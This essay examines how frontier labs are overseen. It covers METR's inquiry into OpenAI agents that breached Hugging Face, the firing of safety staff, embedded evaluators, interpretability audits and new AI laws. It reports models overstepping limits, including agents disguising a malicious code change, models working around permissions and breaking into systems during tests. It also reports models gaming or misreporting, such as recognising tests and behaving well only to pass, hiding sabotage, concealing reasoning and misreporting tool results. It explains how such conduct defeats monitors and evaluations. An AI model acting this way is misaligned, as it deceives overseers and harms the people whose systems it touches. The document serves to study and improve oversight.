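Better access terms would have removed some of the remaining limits. The investigators could not question the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI told them it had also restricted its own researchers from using it. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, although the company often supplied data when they asked.

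The amount of material was a harder problem. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol had also powered about 5% of the attackers. In one case, a Sol agent summarized a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attacker had disguised it with a harmless-looking description. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Three people could not have read everything in six days, but using a different company's model might have reduced this risk.

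OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could describe these terms and say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. It reported that nothing important was missing beyond what it had marked. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version of the report had more than 100. METR also changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback, which it had not done for the Sol evaluation.

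METR admitted in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This concern affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the facts in the report than its choices about what to emphasize.

OpenAI later cited the report in its reply to a letter from Representative Greg Casar about several security incidents. Casar's office called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested. The report covered only one of the incidents, and OpenAI had helped set the terms of the investigation, so it was not enough to resolve questions about all of them.

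### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Wang was a program manager.

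OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune but did not say what the violations were. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

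The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to a joint letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

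Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. In the letter, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, a technology news outlet. They also feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

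The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a confidentiality rule while doing it, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively. OpenAI could have strengthened its case without publishing any secrets by having an independent reviewer examine the evidence and report whether the violations were real.

OpenAI has not ended METR's access so far. On October 22, METR published results from a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In November, OpenAI signed another agreement with METR. But the dismissals could still harm evaluations in ways the agreements wouldn't show. The Hugging Face investigators learned a lot from talking with nine OpenAI researchers. If employees now fear they could lose their jobs for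 answering frankly, evaluators may get every file they were promised but not be told which ones matter.

### Who controls the questions

Critics of the Hugging Face report mostly praised the investigators but objected to the terms they worked under. They said that the team was tiny and that the agreed questions did not cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern or how it had arisen. Some argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. They pointed to American air-crash investigators, who do not need an airline's goodwill to examine the wreckage.

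According to The Decoder, METR said in July that a full investigation should try to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and examine whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. That could take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was narrower, and at the time of the report nobody outside OpenAI had done a full one.

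Labs have a real security concern, because evaluators may learn how a company trains its models or how to get past its safeguards, and a leak could help rivals or criminals. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check its reports for secrets. It also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026). Even so, METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

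Security can justify withholding technical details, but readers may then be unable to check an evaluator's conclusions. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October study of AI-assisted research, saying that the information could speed up other developers. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but it wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment about evidence that other experts might have interpreted differently.

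Security is a weaker reason for excluding a topic from an evaluation than for withholding details. OpenAI could have let METR assess whether its safeguards had failed and then removed the dangerous details from the report. Instead, it excluded the question, so METR could not form a view on it.

Outside investigations also take a lot of money and staff time. METR used about $400,000 of computing credit in its six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff had to assemble data while their own investigation was still going on. OpenAI initially declined to provide a fuller set of transcripts because of the time it would take, then supplied most of what METR wanted less than two weeks later. The expense is a good reason to reserve deep investigations for serious incidents, but it doesn't justify avoiding them, given how much a frontier lab already spends on computing.

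The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest constraint to remove. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says METR's ability to conduct audits depends on companies' willingness to give access and on whether it can hire enough talent without neglecting its main priority, the science of evaluation. Money is less of an obstacle than it was, as METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But evaluators have to understand frontier models about as well as the people who build them, and the labs are competing to hire anyone with that knowledge.

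Evaluators also have reason to cooperate with labs, even on imperfect terms. No law required OpenAI to give METR access, and a more hostile evaluator might have been given none. Friendly relations haven't prevented criticism, either. In May, METR publicly disputed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February report. Cooperation is a sensible way to develop methods, but it leaves an evaluator's access least secure when its findings are most damaging.

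### A standards body and evaluators inside the labs

In July 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body for testing frontier models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The body would follow the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that writes rules for American brokers under government supervision and can fine them or expel them from the business.

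Such a body could give every lab the same tests, make it harder for a lab to pick a lenient examiner, and pool scarce experts. Its value would depend on which of the financial regulator's features the labs copied. If it had common tests but no penalties, results would be easier to compare, but it would not make anyone act on them. And if the labs paid for the body and chose its leaders, they could jointly influence its standards.

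Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, with employee-like access, to verify that companies keep their safety commitments. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. It also gave them company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic has no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

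A visiting investigator has to ask for a dataset and may not know that a better one exists. An outside evaluator with an employee's access can come across it, follow a problem over several months, and notice when a company's practice differs from its description. But working beside the same people every day can make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass them, and a promise not to veto conclusions does not by itself guarantee that readers will see the evidence.

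Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge in September. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the program fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI called the program a first phase, so it may still expand. The company has also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require embedded evaluators.

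Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese labs test one another's models before release. Rivals have the necessary skills and little reason to be lenient. They also have reasons to exaggerate a competitor's faults or learn its secrets, so a neutral party would probably have to settle disputes.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She wanted standards for measurement, ways to report failed checks to the people affected, clear responsibilities, and a requirement to fix what testers find. The access proposals cover only some of this. An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop will probably find more problems than one with a week's access to a model, but the company can still decide not to fix them.

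### When an evaluator objects

None of the evaluations described here had a consequence fixed in advance. METR compared Sol with a threshold in OpenAI's framework, but the framework gave METR's opinion no formal force. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review in certain cases, though the reviewer can only criticize.

Evaluators can't trigger a delay, but they can refuse an engagement, publish a critical conclusion where their terms allow it, or tell readers that a company removed important evidence. That last right is useful because a company that redacts heavily can no longer present the report as complete. All of these sanctions work by embarrassing the company, so they work only if journalists, customers or officials pay attention.

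Outside evaluators are best at checking the material that labs give them. METR found that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was badly incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a much better one. Members of the public could not have found this problem themselves. They also mostly can't check the evaluators, so it matters a great deal that METR publishes its terms, conflicts of interest and doubts. Much of what is known about the limits of METR's access comes from METR itself.

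The labs have given outside evaluators computing credit and staff time, and the evaluations have brought the labs some unwelcome publicity. No evaluator's objection visibly delayed a release in any of these cases. METR's conclusions about Sol and Anthropic's summer models were broadly reassuring. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, though it thought they might have crossed a warning threshold. No outside evaluator has yet publicly told a frontier lab before a launch that its model is too dangerous to release.

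## Interpretability as part of the audit before release

Outside evaluators mostly study a model's behavior, so they could miss a model that behaves well only during tests. Interpretability researchers instead study its internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a text and answering it. Some labs now use interpretability methods in alignment audits, which check a model for hidden goals or other unwanted tendencies before release.

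Interpretability researchers originally hoped to do much more than audit models before release. As Amodei explained in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an ordinary program does something because a person programmed it to, but nobody writes a language model's behavior that way. Developers train a network on data and get a working system without knowing how it works. Because researchers can see every number in the network, they hoped to work backward from the numbers to the mechanism. Astral Codex Ten's introduction, *The Story So Far*, describes the hope of finding and redesigning the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias.

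A full account of how a model works might also let a developer verify that it is safe. A deceptive model could tell testers what they wanted to hear, but faking its own computation seemed much harder. Amodei thought recent breakthroughs had put interpretability on the right track, but warned that AI was advancing so fast that interpretability also had to advance quickly to "mature in time to matter."

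### Features, probes and steering

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction, called a feature. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so many researchers assumed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. They built sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts.

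A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rebuilds the activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. If *h* is the list of activations, the SAE gives each feature a strength *f* and adds up the features' directions *d*:

*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

In a common version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

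The first part is the error in the reconstruction. The second part penalizes the SAE for using many features, and *λ* sets the strength of that penalty. A sentence about Moscow might activate a feature for Russia, another for cities and a few for grammar, while thousands of others stay at zero. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The features never capture all of the activity, because the reconstruction is never perfect.

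A probe is simpler. A researcher collects texts in which a concept is present and others in which it is absent, then fits a formula that tells their activations apart:

*P*(concept present) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))]

Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results, and *b* is a constant. If the weighted sum plus *b* is 2, the probe gives an 88% probability that the concept is present. Probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed *h*. But a probe detects only the concept it was fitted to, while an SAE can find one that nobody thought to look for.

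Researchers can also change the activations, which is called steering. They record the activations for two contrasting prompts and subtract one set from the other to get a direction, *v*, that represents the contrast. While the model runs, they replace *h* with *h* − *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change. If the model then behaves differently, the direction probably influences the behavior rather than merely correlating with it.

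### An audit with a known answer

When an audit finds nothing wrong with a real model, the auditor can't tell whether the model has no faults or the audit missed them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues therefore created a model with a known fault. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden objective, then had other researchers investigate the model without knowing the objective.

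Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly work against people's interests, says that the investigators identified the behavior and traced its cause. Planting the objective in the model they investigated had taken heavy-handed training, and the model still readily confessed until researchers trained it intensively not to. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that a small departure from its normal training is unlikely to produce a subtly misaligned model.

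The further training also shows why internal access matters. A person who can only chat with a model depends on its answers, and a developer can train it not to give the revealing ones. SAEs offer another way to get that information. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) mentions extracting a hidden goal among the discoveries that SAEs have helped researchers make.

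A newer tool has been tested more directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation will be wrong. The researchers had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with this tool did better than agents without it. Some succeeded without seeing the model's training data. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true.

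Audits can sometimes find faults without internal access. In a later exercise, Anthropic instructed models to show odd behaviors, and an automated audit based on conversations alone identified 7 out of 10 with no human help. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research. An internal check might help most with this kind of fault, because it is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. Anthropic ran all these exercises on weaker models than Opus 4.6 and had not repeated all of them with its newest tools and most capable models. The Marks experiment was the only one in which researchers had worked extensively to make the fault hard to find.

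### A perfect score that meant little

Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When a team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

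The team also compared versions of the model from different stages of training. Anthropic later described the result as a dramatic increase in the model's awareness, during alignment tests, that it was being evaluated. Analysis of the model's internals had thus exposed a fault in the tests that running more of the same tests would not have revealed.

A simplified calculation shows how much test awareness can distort a result. Let *m* be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and *s* the share of test cases in which it does suspect one and behaves perfectly. The tester will observe a rate of *m*(1 − *s*). If *m* is 8% and *s* is 95%, the observed rate is 0.4%. Running ten times as many tests would only measure the 0.4% more precisely. If the next model scores better, the tester can't tell from the score alone whether it behaves better or spots tests more often.

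This weakens every test of behavior, including red-teaming and outside evaluation. Apollo Research received an early version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. Apollo found no extreme misalignment, but the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. In the statement Anthropic published with the model, Apollo asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

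Test awareness also affects measurements of dangerous abilities, since a model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly to avoid tighter safeguards. When Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Opus 4.6 on a set of questions about practical biology, the model's scores did not change significantly. This result is mildly reassuring, but only about that set of questions, a test that Anthropic's scaling policy did not require.

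Steering does not make the tests fully reliable. Changing a model's activations can disturb its behavior in other ways, so some of the 8% for Sonnet 4.5 may have been a side effect. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that a behavior depends on test awareness. To check for side effects in Opus 4.6, Anthropic also steered it with directions derived from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These had much smaller effects on misbehavior than the most effective test-awareness direction.

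### Inside Opus 4.6

In its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used SAE features, steering, and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and lead to an output. It also used an "activation oracle," a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report using their natural language autoencoders in the same audit.

Anthropic gave the model a math tool that returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, then investigated why the model reported the tool's result as 491. Features related to deception were active, which suggested that the model was lying. But the attribution graph indicated that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's output when it wrote its reply.

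The deception features became active after the model had written the number, and the oracle described the next step as completing "a deceptive response." Anthropic concluded that the model had not inserted the number to deceive, but had afterwards recognized that its report was misleading. Any single method would have shown only part of what happened, and a researcher who stopped at the first deception feature would have got the cause wrong.

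Other investigations helped explain behavior that had looked merely strange:

| What researchers observed | What the internal analysis suggested |
|---|---|
| An early version answered an English message about drinking vodka late at night in Russian | The model had inferred that the user's native language was Russian before any direct cue |
| During training, the model repeatedly calculated 24 and then wrote 48 | It had memorized 48, because the training data wrongly rewarded that answer |
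| An early version, asked about animal welfare in the format of a published safety experiment, cited company instructions that nobody had given it | The final version no longer cited them in Anthropic's check, but its activations still linked the prompt to the experiment |

The animal welfare case shows how tests become less useful once researchers publish them, because later models may learn about the experiment from their training data and recognize the scenario. In its written answer, the final version of Opus 4.6 gave no sign of recognizing the scenario.

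Anthropic also tried to find out whether test awareness was hiding worse behavior in Opus 4.6. It built four steering directions from contrasts such as testing versus conversation and fiction versus reality. It subtracted each from the model's activations at about a tenth of their typical size, roughly the strongest setting that kept odd outputs negligible. Subtracting the testing-versus-conversation direction moderately increased misaligned behavior in automated conversations, mostly through cooperation with harmful requests and instructions. The rate of misaligned behavior was higher than Opus 4.5's without steering but lower than Sonnet 4.5's.

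In scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, frame a person for a crime or sabotage research, misbehavior stayed near zero even when steering made the model mention tests much less often. But steering did not remove the suspicion itself, which weakens the evidence that the model would behave well if it didn't suspect a test. According to the activation oracle, the model very often suspected the blackmail scenario was a test without saying so. Steering made this unspoken suspicion less common, but the rate remained fairly high.

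The oracle's figures also need some caution, because false positives could inflate them. Anthropic sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the model as suspicious if the oracle's description of any point mentioned an evaluation. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation at 2% of points, independently of one another, it would flag about 64% of transcripts from a model that suspected nothing (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Anthropic did not publish an error rate that would show how much this mattered, though the drop under steering suggests that the oracle was detecting something real.

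Suspicion of a test may also be part of how the model recognizes misuse, as Anthropic itself has suggested. A request for help with a crime looks like a test partly because it looks like a crime, so the model might show the same caution in real use. If so, suppressing test awareness makes the model seem more dangerous than it is.

None of these findings changed the release. Anthropic reported some increase in misaligned behavior in specific areas, including the ability to hide sabotage, but said that none of it affected the deployment assessment. It did use the interpretability work to argue that the model was unlikely to have hidden goals. Researchers had spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation, which Anthropic thought would probably have revealed a harmful goal active across many situations, but not one that appeared only in situations nobody studied.

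The *Sabotage Risk Report* also says that the field was still far from its original goal. Anthropic did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict from them. It compared the problem to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in a person. So it combined the internal findings with tests, records of real use, and limits on what the model was able to do.

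### Mythos Preview and models that write less down

By April 2026, analysis of a model's internals had its own section of more than 30 pages in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic monitored the model's activations across many training transcripts and studied what happened inside it when it took destructive actions. Anthropic also examined cases in which the model hid wrongdoing, such as working around its permissions or getting access to the correct answer. It also looked for signs that the model was aware of the graders scoring its work in training but didn't say so.

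Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, not because of these findings. It described the model as its best-aligned so far by essentially every available measure. But it rated the overall risk from misalignment as higher than for previous models, though still very low, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

Reading a model's written reasoning takes less work than analyzing its internals, but it has been getting less informative. In one sabotage test, Opus 4.5 mentioned its secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had already reported a similar decline with Astra.

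### Two teams change their aim

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping they would translate any activation into understandable parts. The team measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE reconstructed the activations with a given number of features. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues called this a significant tactical error. Nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable, or what a lower error would allow a researcher to do.

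The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this proved mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. On test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, they did no better than a direction taken from one pair of prompts. The team still considered SAEs powerful for discovering the unexpected, but thought that researchers who already know what to look for would do better to build a dataset for it. It made SAEs a lower priority.

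The team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems whose solutions would help make very capable AI safe. Researchers choose a measurable task related to one of these problems, try the simplest method first, and add complexity only if that fails. Nanda and colleagues still described the older goal as one bet among several, but said that near-complete reverse-engineering felt "far out of reach."

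OpenAI uses internal analysis more routinely in its monitoring, where classifiers screen a model's activations and automated investigators then examine the suspicious cases. Two stages make sense because serious misbehavior is rare. Suppose 100 of a million runs are dangerous, and a classifier that needs little compute catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will raise about 10,000 alarms, fewer than 1 in 100 of them real. If the investigators dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep all the real ones, about half of the remaining alarms will be real, and people can review them.

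Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning has become less useful as evidence. Another is that investigators need to explain incidents, such as Claude breaking into real systems during tests, and want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

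Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Work on the older methods also continues at Anthropic. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, included new work on SAEs from its fellowship program.

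### Learning or accommodation

There is good evidence that these teams learned something. DeepMind's researchers tested a prediction about their own method and published the disappointing result, though they had spent a year on SAEs and had no obvious reason to undersell them. Steering with the simpler method raised Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment from 0% to about 8%, and a lab looking only for reassurance would have kept the original score.

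The choice of goals is harder to separate from the labs' needs. Both teams work for companies that release models several times a year, and research that produces results within 18 months suits that schedule. Monitors and explanations of incidents help a company run its products and answer its critics. A method for proving that a network is safe might take a decade, might never work, and could produce an unwelcome result about a model the company wants to sell.

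Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind respond that they would favor quick feedback even if human-level AI were 20 years away, because long projects without clear milestones tend to drift. They also think partial understanding can be very useful, as it was with Sonnet 4.5. Nobody had a full account of how that model recognized tests, but the intervention still exposed the problem.

The learning explanation is convincing for the methods but only partly convincing for the goal, because the failure of SAEs to deliver a full explanation doesn't show that nothing else could. The labs adopted the parts of interpretability that fit their release process, including probes, steering and explanations of particular behaviors. They did not get the part that might have let them verify a model's safety, and their leading teams now spend less effort looking for it. The teams have said so openly, rather than presenting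 the smaller achievement as the larger one.

### Detection is not prevention

Even if the tools work, critics can object that finding a problem does not stop it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm when a detection triggers an automatic safeguard or a human review. Without either, a monitor only produces a record. The primer adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

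Opus 4.6 illustrates the objection. Anthropic found that the model sometimes misreported what its tools had returned, traced part of the cause, and released the model with that tendency still present. The fault was fairly minor and the decision was defensible, but it rested on the company's own judgment of the risk. Anthropic would have been equally free to decide whether to release the model if the same analysis had found a more serious fault.

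Detection also fails if nobody has switched it on. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. That monitor was not running at the time. Henry also searched METR's 91-page report on the incident and OpenAI's 51-page one, and found no mention of interpretability or activations in either. Neither report offers an examination of the models' internal activity as evidence, though someone may have examined it.

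The objection is weaker for findings that lead to a repair. If a model writes 48 because the training data rewarded the wrong answer, the developer can correct the data. A developer could also train the model against a detector, but the model might learn to avoid triggering the detector while keeping the fault. Anthropic says it did not train Opus 4.6 to score well on its internal monitors, which helps keep them informative. A developer that takes this approach has to prevent problems in other ways, such as improving the training data, restricting access or deciding not to release the model.

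OpenAI has gone furthest in connecting detection to action, by requiring staff to pause a flagged activity they can't quickly clear. That requirement applies while a model is running, and audits before release have nothing comparable.

### What an internal finding can set in motion

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a level of hidden deception or unspoken test awareness that would block a launch. Setting one would be difficult, because the measurements are rough and a fixed limit could tempt staff to choose the most lenient tool. A lab could still commit to a more modest step, such as delaying a release when an outside evaluator says that test awareness has made its results uninformative. Apollo said this about its tests of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic published the statement and released the model.

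People outside a lab can rarely audit a model's internals, because doing so requires access to the model's activations and the lab keeps the weights secret. OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire, an interpretability company, may give one outside group a larger role, but it does not give Goodfire a say over releases.

Outsiders can check the methods better than the findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained tools for popular open models, so independent researchers can look for errors in the approach. But they can't repeat the analysis on Opus 4.6 or see the transcripts Anthropic chose not to publish. This limit matters more than it would for an ordinary benchmark because the tools can produce a plausible but false description.

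So far, this work has taken researchers' time, as in Anthropic's investigation of Opus 4.6, and extra computing, as in OpenAI's monitoring. Neither company has reported delaying or withholding a model because of something its researchers saw in the model's internal activity.

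## What changed when the practices were written into law

A lab that broke its own safety policy used to face only criticism. California, New York and the European Union have since turned parts of these policies into legal duties.

The first serious American attempt to write safety practices into law, California's SB 1047, went further than the laws that followed. It would have required developers to be able to shut their largest models down completely. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a rule for only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The next year its author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, a narrower bill about disclosure. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources, including Encode and the Secure AI Project. *Toward a Federal Framework*,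 a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research center CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

### Three laws built on company frameworks

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 300 times as many as GPT-3 needed, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, so some form of system card is now compulsory.

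A company normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and the maximum penalty is $1 million (BillTrack50).

The biggest change under SB 53 is that a company must follow the framework it publishes. The company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A commitment to pause would therefore be legally binding until the company removed it from the framework.

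Outsiders can't easily tell which companies the law covers because labs rarely disclose how much computing they use. Using estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above the computing threshold, all from xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic published a compliance framework anyway, which suggests that it expects to be covered.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same size thresholds and the same requirement to publish a framework and follow it. Companies generally have 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that rule.

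The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code that explains how to comply with it. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations counts as one of these by default, whatever the developer's revenue, and regulators can add smaller models. These duties took effect in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

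Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to write a safety framework and carry it out. They send the framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries if doing so would help reduce the risks. They must report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

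| Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Follow; send to the regulator |
| Report on each model | Publish at release | Publish at release | Send to the regulator; summary if needed |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used | Required, with exceptions |
| Red-teaming | No set method | No set method | One of several accepted methods |
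| Interpretability audit | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Pause | Not required | Not required | No going ahead while the company judges the risk unacceptable |

Neither state law requires a pause. CSIS found that the shutdown provision in SB 1047 had lost support and that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included one.

The EU Code comes closest to the pause commitment of 2023. A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company with lenient criteria can comply without ever stopping. Unlike with a voluntary promise, the AI Office can question the company's judgment. Under the act, the Commission can also ask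 a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing.

### A second document for the regulator

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to these laws by writing new documents, separate from their existing safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one that could go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that exceed legal requirements. The new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations.

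The documents that companies write to comply with the law cover some dangers that their voluntary policies have dropped. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to hacking. Anthropic's compliance framework covers all three because of how SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its governance framework covers harmful manipulation, which the EU Code treats as a serious risk.

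The legal force of a promise to stop work depends on which document contains it. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law. If OpenAI's rule about halting development of a Critical model appears only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could argue that breaking the rule does not violate SB 53.

Keeping the documents separate is defensible. If regulators could fine a company for missing any goal it published, its lawyers would remove the ambitious ones. A separate voluntary policy lets staff promise more than the law requires and revise the promise when it works badly, as Karnofsky wanted.

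So far, keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework has done little to protect the stronger promises. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, about two months after it published its compliance framework. The separation probably didn't cause this, since staff had been discussing the change for more than a year. A single document wouldn't have prevented it either, because SB 53 would only have required Anthropic to publish its reasons, which it did anyway. But a company can now weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document that the state enforces, which makes a strong promise somewhat easier to drop.

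### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in hacking ability, and the group argued that it lacked the safeguards against misaligned behavior that the Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). No penalty appears to have followed. A company that writes its own rules can also benefit from their ambiguities. Since May, an accuser would also have to show that the governance framework contains the promise.

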